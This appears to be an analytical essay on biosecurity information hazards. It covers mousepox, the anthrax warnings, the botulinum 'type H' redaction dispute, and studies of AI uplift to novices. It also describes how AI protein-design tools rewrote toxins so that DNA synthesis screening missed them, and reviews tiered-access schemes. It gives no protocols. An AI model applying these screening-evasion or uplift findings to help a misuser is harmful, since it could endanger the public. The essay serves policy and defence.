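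Scattered hints slow a misuser down for the same reason. This protection has weakened because large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can retrieve and integrate scientific information (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). An author therefore has to judge a new sentence together with the conference talks, interviews and earlier papers that a reader could combine with it.

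### Judging a single detail

The model helps explain the rules of thumb that Lewis and colleagues give for judging how hazardous information is. Two of these are to compare the information with what is already public and to look for the hardest missing piece. However alarming a hint sounds, it reveals nothing if it only rules out routes that everyone has already ruled out. If a project needs a material, a design and a technique, the design is of little use to someone with no prospect of getting the other two, but very useful to someone who already has them.

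Another rule is that information is most hazardous when it makes up for whatever lack is holding the misuser back. A drawing of a tool that any beginner could use would replace a lockpicker's years of practice, and a cheaper process would reduce the money needed. In the model, such a detail lowers the cost of 4 or raises an unskilled misuser's 25 per cent chance of managing the job, so it can reverse a decision that the existence claim left unchanged.

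The model also shows why Lewis and colleagues want authors to allow for equipment getting cheaper. If a trial costs 1 today and 0.2 in ten years, withholding the route protects people now but will no longer do so then, even if nobody leaks it. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, they lean towards caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. They also conclude that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable, which is an argument for telling at least some people enough to study it.

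### Tacit knowledge and AI assistance

Even a misuser who has the written method may lack the tacit knowledge needed to carry it out. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes tacit knowledge as skill that people cannot readily write down and instead learn by doing or by watching somebody else. Some of it is "weak", meaning that somebody could write it down but has not. Some is bodily, like a feel for handling delicate materials, and people cannot learn it from a text without practice. Some is collective and exists only among specialists who are used to working together.

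Published methods don't show how much craft skill an experiment needs. The researcher Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists who had built a poliovirus from synthetic genetic material in 2002, and found that one of the hardest steps depended on craft skills that the published protocols did not indicate. Jefferson and colleagues also cite studies of student teams in a synthetic biology competition, who had equipment, supervisors and a legal project. Even so, one student who had planned to learn some laboratory work over the summer gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to both learn the basics and apply them.

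The need for tacit knowledge makes a leaked method less dangerous, and researchers are now testing whether AI assistance reduces this protection. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outscoring 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Such questions test knowledge that people can put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical skills that they can't. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus, using harmless materials. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off.

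Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The group with AI did better on some measures. More of them grew cells successfully (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), though chance could still explain the gap, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if people learn the missing skill by watching. The AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the last.

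The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that it made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial also casts some doubt on whether tacit knowledge is a barrier. Its designers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor, but more than half of those without AI managed it.

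AI clearly helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs outperformed both novices who had only the internet and experts. Chan and colleagues report that, across eight sets of tasks, the novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. They also report a dissenting analysis, according to which people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus. Companies do not always test whether AI helps with the laboratory work itself. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how much two models helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the comparison could not measure hands-on skill. Reflection is now in the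 early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

AI probably weakens the barriers posed by the three kinds of tacit knowledge at different speeds. A model trained on thousands of papers can supply much of what people could have written down but did not. Physical skill is harder to convey in text, but a misuser might be able to use robots instead. Chan and colleagues describe AI-directed robots that grow cells about as well as people do. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more than help to novices and comes sooner. Chan and colleagues also expect people with some university training to gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The written method may have been the main thing such people were missing, and an author who publishes it can no longer count on their lack of practice to make it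 useless.

### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers published an account of a modified mousepox virus. According to *Dual-use decision making*, it killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 per cent of those with genetic resistance. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which raised the fear that the same kind of change would let smallpox escape its vaccine. The researchers had been trying to control mouse populations by making mice infertile, and Jefferson and colleagues stress that nobody had designed the virus to be deadlier.

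Cutting the methods section would not have made this paper safe, because the hazardous part was the discovery that one kind of change had this effect. A capable virologist who knew that would have needed few further instructions. In the model's terms, a single sentence established that success was possible and identified the route. Other scientists at the same institution replied that the result was predictable. If they were right, specialists learned little from the paper, and it mainly helped people who were less likely to be able to use it.

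According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged publication safer largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. A warning that some unnamed change could defeat a vaccine would not have helped such a group, because it would not have told them what to avoid. Some experts also valued the paper because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. Knowing only that such a change was possible could have been enough to support that work.

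Anyone trying to misuse the result would still have had to obtain smallpox, which has been eradicated, and make the change work in it. The Soviet weapons programme often found that a microbe engineered to gain one trait lost another. Lewis and colleagues nonetheless think that the paper supplied a large part of what a motivated attacker would need. They also think that publishing such a result needs a stronger justification because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

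### Al-Qaeda and the American warnings

The best evidence for an attention hazard is a message found on a computer in Kabul. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief about biological weapons. He said the group had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they could be made simply from easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then US defence secretary, had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Al-Qaeda's programme began in May 1999, with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000.

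Lewis and colleagues cite the case as one in which American concern prompted the programme, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The warnings probably did not create al-Qaeda's wish for weapons of mass destruction, though they may well have directed it towards biology. George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest in such weapons to the 1995 nerve-gas attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a long-standing ambition, which bin Laden described as a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript by a purported member of al-Qaeda's council, according to which the group wanted a deterrent against the United States and tried to get nuclear weapons first.

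Redacting methods would have made no difference, because the warnings contained none. They drew attention to a type of weapon and made it sound cheap and easy, which in the model raises a group's estimate of its chance of success and lowers its estimate of the cost. Al-Qaeda did not find it easy. Its first microbiologist failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the United States and its allies attacked Afghanistan in 2001. A US commission later found that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first thought, but the group still lacked materials and specialists. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, acquired only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

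The claim that the weapons were easy to make was false, so it was not strictly an information hazard, but it had the same effect on the decision to start developing them. American officials could have argued for better defences without making that claim. Such restraint has limits, because no wording can keep the subject of a public ban secret. Lewis and colleagues recount that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began to develop its own.

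### The atomic bomb

After the bombings of August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Wiener, writing in the 1950s, called this the one secret about the bomb that the United States might have kept, and thought the country had given it away "without the least inhibition". He argued that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer works on it differently and is already some fifty per cent of the way there. Because scientific talent and laboratories were so widely distributed, he expected others to need only a few years.

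The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and it cannot be confirmed from the history. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it had started its programme before Hiroshima and had spies inside the American one, so its speed is weak evidence of how much the announcement alone helped. But Wiener's argument fits the model well on who benefits from an existence claim. A large state could fund and staff the search, and its main reason to hesitate was the risk of spending a fortune on something that might never work, a risk that Hiroshima removed.

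Knowing that a nuclear weapon was possible did not help small groups build one. Al-Qaeda, for example, had no doubt that the bomb was possible but could not make one. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon.

### When withholding the method protects

The value of separation depends on what is holding the likely misuser back.

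| Main obstacle for the misuser | What the existence claim gives away | What withholding the method achieves |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown method that is expensive to find | Little, since the search remains | A great deal |
| Doubt that the thing is possible, in someone able to do it | A great deal | Some delay while they search |
| Never having considered it | A great deal, if the publicity reaches them | Almost nothing, and obvious secrecy may add to the interest |
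| Lack of materials, money or practical skill | Little | Little, unless the method makes up for the lack |

A single report can reach misusers in all four positions, so the author has to decide which could do the most harm. This decision is easier for a nuclear weapon, which few actors could build, than for a software flaw, which one person might exploit.

An author can rarely learn what a stranger doubts, but can usually find out whether the possibility is already common knowledge. If ministers and newspapers discuss it every week, saying again that it can be done gives away little, and the author should focus on protecting the method. If nobody has mentioned it, cutting the methods section protects much less, and the timing and audience of the claim matter more. The author can then tell the people able to reduce the danger first, and later publish the finding in dry language, without calling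 the attack easy or ranking it above others. Cohen's bag of sugar contained no information about how to make anthrax, but people remembered it, and investigators in Afghanistan reportedly found a photograph of him holding it.

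## When withheld details keep others from checking the claim

Withholding the details of a dangerous finding also makes it harder for readers to discover that the finding is wrong. The H5N1 dispute provided no test of this, because both journals eventually published the papers in full. But in October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers about a new botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence. The papers reported that no available antitoxin worked against it, and more than a year passed before other scientists announced that one did.

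### A toxin without an antidote

Botulinum toxin causes botulism, a paralysing illness that can kill. It is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case terrorists use it. By 2013 scientists had identified seven types, A to G, the last in 1970. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, thought they had found an eighth, which they called type H, in a sample from a baby with botulism. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, they concluded this after none of the seven antitoxins neutralised the toxin in mice.

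The journal normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database. Arnon's group asked to withhold this one because it feared somebody would use the sequence to make a poison that doctors could not treat, and the editors waived the rule. David Hooper, the deputy editor, thought the discovery was too important to delay and said the journal would publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed. In WKNO's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013), he added that, as he understood it, people working on countermeasures would have access to the data. Gilberto Chavez, an official at the California department, argued in Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* that developing an antitoxin would take many partners and that publishing even part of the information would speed up the work.

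One of the journal's reviewers had advised against this plan. NPR (2014) reported that the reviewer thought releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but saw little value for medicine or biodefence in a paper without it. The reviewer advised waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything. Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 paper the NSABB had first wanted to redact, also thought the Californians should have waited. He pointed out that other laboratories could not use the redacted papers to recognise the new strain.

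### The disputed approval

In an editorial, Hooper and the journal's editor, Martin Hirsch, wrote that the authors had consulted numerous government agencies and "received approval" to publish while withholding the sequence. Hooper told Scientific American that the journal would have been uncomfortable with the arrangement without the agencies' opinions. But the editors knew of the consultations only secondhand.

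In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) wrote on behalf of the US health department that officials had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or reject them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had told reporters that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, but in April 2014 it retracted this statement and said it regretted the error. Arnon had already emailed the editors that the federal government had not recommended withholding it.

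The misunderstanding may have started with a letter in January 2013, in which Korch told Arnon that intelligence, public health and scientific representatives thought he should publish the discovery. By the time the editorial appeared, this seems to have been taken as approval for withholding the sequence. The NSABB could have given an independent opinion, but apparently nobody asked it. David Relman, a member, said that none of the board had heard of the work until the journal sent it to him. So it was Arnon who decided to keep the sequence secret, with the consent of editors who believed the government supported the decision.

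### The delay

Arnon also withheld the bacterial strain that made the toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, needed the strain to find out whether the stockpiled antitoxin would work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks Arnon for the strain |
| May 2012 | Officials from several federal agencies meet Arnon and ask for it again |
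| October 2013 | The two papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | CDC scientists say publicly that the stockpiled antitoxin works, and other government scientists publish the sequence |
| June 2015 | The full study correcting the original claim appears |

Emails that NPR obtained under California's public records law show how frustrated the officials became. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, who ran biodefence research at the NIH, wrote that he would "simply declare defeat" over what might be a serious gap in the country's defences if Arnon offered only more talk. After the papers appeared, researchers outside the government began asking for information too. Andreas Rummel, of Hannover Medical School, wanted at least part of the sequence so that diagnostic laboratories could recognise the toxin in patients. He says Arnon told him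 to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently to suggest that Iranian scientists might misuse the information.

When other laboratories finally tested the strain, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained in NPR's report that the part that attacks nerve cells resembles type F, while the part the immune system recognises resembles type A. Susan Maslanka of the CDC and colleagues there and at the University of Wisconsin reported that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it completely in mice and in cultured nerve cells. Maslanka suggested to CIDRAP that the Californians might have used an older military antitoxin that had lost some of its potency, though she called this a guess.

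Within eleven months of receiving the strain, the CDC knew that its antitoxin worked. If Arnon had sent the strain in 2011 and the work had gone as quickly, the agency would have known this before the two papers came out, and the journal would have had little reason to redact them.

### What remains in dispute

Researchers kept arguing about the toxin after the correction. By convention, a botulinum toxin counts as a new type if antitoxins against the existing types fail to neutralise it, so calling a toxin a new type implies that existing antitoxins won't treat it. Maslanka therefore thought the name "type H" was inappropriate. Other researchers called the toxin FA, after the two types it resembles. In *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies* (2016), Fan, Barash and colleagues, including Arnon, kept the name H and argued that doctors needed a stronger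 antitoxin.

In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, the same group (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019) accepted that type A antitoxin neutralises the toxin and proposed the name HA. They still maintained that it takes far more antitoxin to neutralise than ordinary type A toxin does, and that a single vial might not be enough for some patients. The review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* also reports weaker neutralisation, though how much weaker depends heavily on which antitoxin the researchers used. The original claim that no treatment existed was therefore wrong, but it is still reasonable to worry about how much antitoxin a patient would need. Laboratories on both sides can now test the toxin and publish what they find, which was impossible in 2013.

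### Why the error was hard to correct

The published parts of the papers gave specialists enough information to suspect a mistake. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, pointed out that the strain produces two toxins, one in much larger quantities, which makes it very hard to tell which one is killing the mice. Johnson also doubted whether the authors had checked that their antitoxins worked, and thought their own results fitted a hybrid of types A and F. He was right about the hybrid, but he could not prove it without the strain or the sequence. The redaction excluded him even though he was one of the people best able to find the error, having studied botulinum toxin for 30 years in a laboratory registered to handle it. He later became a co-author of the correction.

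Withholding details will often keep others from checking a claim, because checking a dangerous result takes much the same knowledge as reproducing it. Neither the public nor most scientists can do the checking. If the few specialists who can have no access to the details, readers must rely almost entirely on the authors' competence, and they tend to err on the side of believing a warning about a deadly poison. The California department did not reply to Johnson's letter. The editors replied that they had never meant to keep the information from reputable scientists and had expected Arnon to share it, but their arrangement had not required him to.

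Leaving the sequence out of the journal kept it from the public, but refusing to send the strain and the sequence to registered laboratories did more of the damage, because it kept both from the people who could test the claim. An author can leave a sequence out of a paper and still send it, with the strain, to those laboratories. The CDC did not need a published sequence to test its antitoxin, and once it had the strain, scientists could work out the sequence themselves.

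The journal planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed, but one had existed all along, and nobody could know this without testing the strain. If the toxin really had resisted treatment, the plan would have had a different problem. Lewis and colleagues observe that restricting access to the toxin and its sequence severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment, which probably slowed development of the antitoxin that release depended on. Qualified laboratories needed access in either case, to discover the mistake if the claim was false and to start on an antitoxin if it was true.

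Only a few laboratories would have needed the withheld details to check the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a redacted claim is wrong, and that each laboratory with the details has a 30 per cent chance of finding the error within a year and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the details. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one finds the error is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. Doubling the number to ten raises the chance of finding the error only to 97 per cent, but nearly doubles the chance of a leak. This calculation assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If all five tested the toxin with the same weakened antitoxin, they could all repeat the same error.

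### Prudence and self-interest

Relman defended the redaction when the papers appeared. He said there would be no defence if somebody misused the toxin the authors described, and he called their decision responsible and prudent. He thought some findings were too risky to publish in full immediately but should not be made officially secret, because secrecy would hinder work on countermeasures. Like Keim in the H5N1 case, he accepted that withholding details gives only temporary protection, and he warned that doing it casually or often would endanger research.

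Two months later, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, praised the journal for doing what the NSABB had first recommended for the H5N1 papers. Relman and Paul Keim, the board's former acting chair, were among the co-authors. The group knew of no earlier life sciences paper that a journal had redacted for security reasons. They expected the secrecy to be short, because a specific antitoxin seemed feasible before long. They also listed the usual scientific objections to redaction, including that it stops others from reproducing a study and removes data needed to support its conclusions. Both objections turned out to apply here. The group asked how responsible scientists would get the data to confirm the work, but commended the arrangement before anyone had answered.

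Keim returned to the case in June 2015, in a commentary published with the correction. CIDRAP reports that he still approved of the redaction in principle. The authors had recognised the danger themselves, the journal had spread the warning without the enabling information, and vetted laboratories had eventually tested the claim without giving the strain to anyone who might misuse it. But he objected to how long this took. He thought the strain could have gone to other laboratories sooner, perhaps even before publication, and that the authors could have shared the sequence confidentially under the contracts scientists already use to exchange materials. He also wrote that it is unethical to "impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives".

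A scientist who withholds a dangerous discovery can gain from doing so, because others cannot publish on it, catch up, or refute the result if it is wrong. This does not prove that Arnon had such motives. Leonard Smith, an army toxin researcher and a friend of his, thought Arnon feared releasing something that could later harm the United States. Arnon's precautions suggest that the fear was sincere. He told the editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives, in case of hackers. The California department said it rarely discovered anything of this kind and had chosen to proceed carefully.

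Outsiders can seldom tell whether a scientist is withholding data out of caution or self-interest, because the refusal and the explanation would be the same. It is more useful to ask who decides whether the data is released. Keim proposed giving the data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date after which the authors would have to release it. Either measure would limit what a self-interested author could gain by withholding data, with little harm to an author who was honestly cautious.

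Rummel also doubted that the secrecy protected anyone. He argued that the sequence alone would yield only a bare toxin, without the proteins that normally stabilise it, and he saw no threat in that. Smith said he did not know whether Arnon's fears were justified. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because even state programmes had struggled to spread such toxins effectively. They concluded that assessing the risk faster may have justified at least limited disclosure.

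### Conditions for a correctable redaction

Some editors take these difficulties as a reason not to redact at all. *Nature* decided in 2012 not to remove key findings from papers or send them only to selected readers, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Campbell thought such a system would be unworkable, for practical reasons much like those raised at the WHO's Geneva meeting, and also asked who would hold the data. These objections are fair, but the botulinum case suggests how an author and a journal could meet most of them before publication.

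Somebody other than the author should hold the details, and the published paper should name that holder. The H5N1 papers never had one because no agency would take the job, according to NSABB member Ken Berns in *One Study, Two Paths*. In the botulinum case, the holder was the author, who could ignore requests and habitually deleted files, so the data could have been lost. The holder also needs the legal power to keep the details secret. Arnon noted that anyone could ask for the sequence under California's public records law, which was one reason he wanted the journal to defend the redaction in print.

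Qualified checkers need a way to obtain the details, with published criteria and a deadline for replies. The United States already had much of this for dangerous microbes and toxins, since federal rules determine which laboratories may handle them. The CDC and Johnson's laboratory could have received the strain under those rules without any new institution, although scientists abroad, such as Rummel, might have needed an access committee to consider their requests. A journal could also refuse to print a redacted paper until at least one independent laboratory had confirmed its central claim. Here, that would probably have caught the error before the public heard of it.

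Finally, the paper should state when the secrecy will end. A fixed date is hard for an author to evade, but it may arrive while the danger is still real. A condition such as the existence of an antitoxin fits the danger better, if someone other than the author judges whether it has been met. A paper can combine the two by setting a date on which the holder will release the details unless an independent reviewer finds them still too dangerous. The toxin's sequence came out in a less orderly way. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published it in December 2014, after consulting CDC colleagues whose early results had persuaded them that the risk was lower than the original papers had claimed.

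## Giving the details only to vetted readers

A paper on DNA screening, published in *Science* in October 2025, came close to meeting these conditions. The authors left out some of their data and software and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit that decides who may have them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. The H5N1 papers needed such a system in 2012, but the US government could not find one.

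### The weakness in DNA screening

Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Careful suppliers check the customer and screen the order with software that compares the requested sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop and asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this software. The tools rewrote a well-known toxin in thousands of ways intended to preserve its shape, and the software failed to flag the new versions. The team called its work the Paraphrase Project because this was like trying to reword a sentence without changing its meaning.

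The team did all of this on computers and did not make the rewritten toxins, so it could only predict which would still work.

The claim that the hazard exists, the size of the effect and the remedy are all public. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that some screening tools had not reliably detected the redesigned proteins. After updates, the tools caught an average of 97 per cent of those most likely to still work. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that the other 3 per cent still went undetected.

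### Telling the suppliers first

Horvitz's page on *The Paraphrase Project* dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023. Horvitz and Wittmann took the problem to the heads of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and showed the report to a few trusted government contacts. Tests of both companies' screening confirmed the problem. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw defenders do not yet know about.

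The group then had to decide whom else to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. This applies the misuse test to people instead of paragraphs, since telling such a person saves them only a few hours of work.

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. But a fix for one toxin might miss others, so the team extended its tests to 72 proteins and spent about ten months improving the software in confidence. Around July 2024, it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and the updates at the same time. The consortium is an industry body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. The preprint came out five months after the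 members were told, and the *Science* paper followed on 2 October 2025.

Many suppliers had the means to fix most of the flaw in DNA screening before a misuser could read about it. In the H5N1 case, by contrast, Fouchier had announced his result at a conference before the NSABB saw either manuscript. The comparison makes the DNA project look somewhat better than it should, because engineers can update software in a week but nobody can update human immunity to flu that quickly. The order of events also favoured members of the consortium, since a supplier outside it may have learned of the flaw only from the public preprint.

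Deciding what to print took a year and a half to two years by Wittmann's estimate, much longer than the first repair. Some of the experts and officials the team consulted thought such information should never circulate, and others thought nobody could build defences without it. The authors submitted a manuscript that left out the most sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The authors devised the tiers in response.

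### How a reader obtains the details

The authors first asked what someone could do with each item, and whether publishing it would change the risk, given what people could already find or build for themselves. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the authors, said this comparison let them release more than they otherwise would have. The *Science* paper restored a lot of information that the preprint had left out, but still withheld three sets of material.

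| Withheld material | How much it might help a misuser, in the authors' view |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | A bit, by saving the work of generating them |
| The same sequences, with a record of which ones the software caught | Quite a bit, by also saving the work of testing them |
| The complete code | Possibly a great deal, since the whole process is ready to run |

The code is also what a scientist would most want for repeating the study or building better screening, so the authors could not simply destroy it.

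A scientist who wants any of this material applies to IBBIS with a name, an affiliation and an intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Much of the procedure comes from the checks that DNA suppliers already run on customers. Alexanian described the aim as deciding "what gets you out" rather than what gets you in. Applicants should usually succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives refused applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. Successful applicants must sign an agreement on how they will use the material, with non-disclosure terms, before they receive it. IBBIS can also release material publicly once the danger has subsided.

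Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material permanently. If IBBIS can no longer do this, other trusted organisations are to take over. Nobody had made similar arrangements for the botulinum data, which stayed with the author.

IBBIS is a better holder of the details than an author would be, but it is not disinterested. Microsoft funds the scheme and led the research, and Alexanian, who works for IBBIS, co-wrote the paper. A critic who suspected a mistake would therefore have to ask a co-author's employer for the evidence. Written reasons for a refusal help, because the critic can show poor ones to the editors of *Science*. However, Microsoft mentions no deadline for decisions in its descriptions of the scheme, and neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published figures on requests or refusals. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether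 access is as easy as Alexanian hoped.

### Classification and export control

Governments have older ways of restricting who can read something, and both carry heavier penalties than a contract.

| | Classification | Export control | The IBBIS scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | A government licensing office | A committee of experts |
| Who can read the material | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Most people at home, and recipients abroad with a licence | Applicants whom the committee approves |
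| Penalty for passing it on | Prosecution | Fines or prosecution | A claim for breach of contract |
| Main drawback for a report like this one | It shuts out most of the people who must fix the problem | It obstructs foreign colleagues and largely ignores misusers at home | The penalty may not deter someone planning an attack |

Classification would have given the Paraphrase data the strongest protection but made them nearly useless. The companies that had to update their software operate in many countries, and few of their employees are likely to hold an American security clearance. In addition, the US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and these results belonged to a private company.

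Export control fits little better, because it concerns borders. US rules largely exempt openly published research, so posting a file for the whole world may require no licence, while sending it privately to a vetted colleague abroad may require one. The same problem hindered controlled access to the H5N1 papers. People who work on DNA screening evidently keep these rules in mind. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) certifies that it contains no technical data controlled under US arms or export regulations. It also reports that a newer consortium has drawn up agreements for sharing data about flaws in screening tools, modelled on practice in computer security, and is setting up a permanent working group, which may allow the next person who finds a flaw to report it without having Microsoft's contacts.

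The IBBIS scheme has the weakest penalty of the three, and a lawsuit cannot retrieve a file that somebody has posted online. The scheme's protection therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right readers.

### Graded access to biological data

Several groups now want to apply the same procedure to whole collections of biological data, because AI models trained on them could acquire dangerous abilities. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes restrictions that increase with the hazard of the data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which would treat a narrow band of data much as hospitals treat sensitive health records and leave most of the rest open. Michael Imperiale, one of the co-authors, favoured publishing both H5N1 papers in 2012, when the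 NSABB had no graded option to vote for.

Individual developers currently decide what to withhold. According to Euronews (2026), the makers of two leading biological models, Evo and ESM3, kept certain viral sequences out of the training data, but no universal framework requires this. Excluding them gives limited protection when the model is open and the sequences are still public, because others can try to train the model on them.

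Data is easier to restrict before anyone has released it. Jaime Yassif, of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues for managing access to the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years. Yassif considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to reach much further. For the models themselves, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends matching access to each tool's risk while balancing security against fair access. Judd (2026) wants the US Congress to set up a pilot programme for managed access and the White House to produce a single data-use agreement for everybody, which would spare scientists from negotiating separate terms with every data holder.

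These plans are harder to carry out than the IBBIS scheme. Perhaps a few dozen specialists have a good reason to want the Paraphrase code, while a large pathogen dataset could attract thousands of legitimate users. A committee cannot examine thousands of people as closely as a few dozen, and each additional user could leak the data.

### Leaks, delays and unequal access

Even a small scheme will probably leak if it lasts long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people hold a copy of the withheld code and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, through malice or a stolen laptop. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If better security cuts each person's yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the ten-year chance falls to about 18 per cent. An endowment that funds the scheme forever therefore cannot guarantee that the material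 stays secret. The holder could lower the risk by letting readers run the code on the holder's computers instead of giving them copies.

Part of this risk comes from insiders, many of whom never go through the application process. The *Science* paper has 12 authors from eight organisations, and the insiders also include committee members and suppliers' staff. An identity check also establishes only who somebody is today, so it is little help in predicting what that person will want in five years or who will have taken over their email account.

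Limiting the number of readers creates a different problem, because the easiest way to do it is to exclude whole countries. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy* describes a draft rule of December 2025 that would restrict access for requesters from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule covers human genetic data and brain scans and is meant to protect privacy and security, but a holder of hazardous data could easily adopt the same list. For DNA screening this could be self-defeating, because a misuser will look for the supplier with the worst software, and suppliers in an excluded country would have more trouble improving theirs. The IBBIS test of a "recognizable institution" is milder, though a committee in Geneva will recognise some universities more readily than others.

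Delay can make people avoid the official route. In September 2025 NIH (2025) set security standards for its controlled-access repositories. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports that the tighter rules have delayed projects and prompted workarounds. One affected scientist, Andrew Lynn of the University of Louisville, wanted data from a study of children's brain development and found that the data were now covered by a federal protocol for highly sensitive information. Waiting a few months for such data is a nuisance, but even a few weeks could be disastrous for a laboratory that has just found a new virus in a patient. Any scheme that covers pathogen data therefore needs an emergency route that works within hours.

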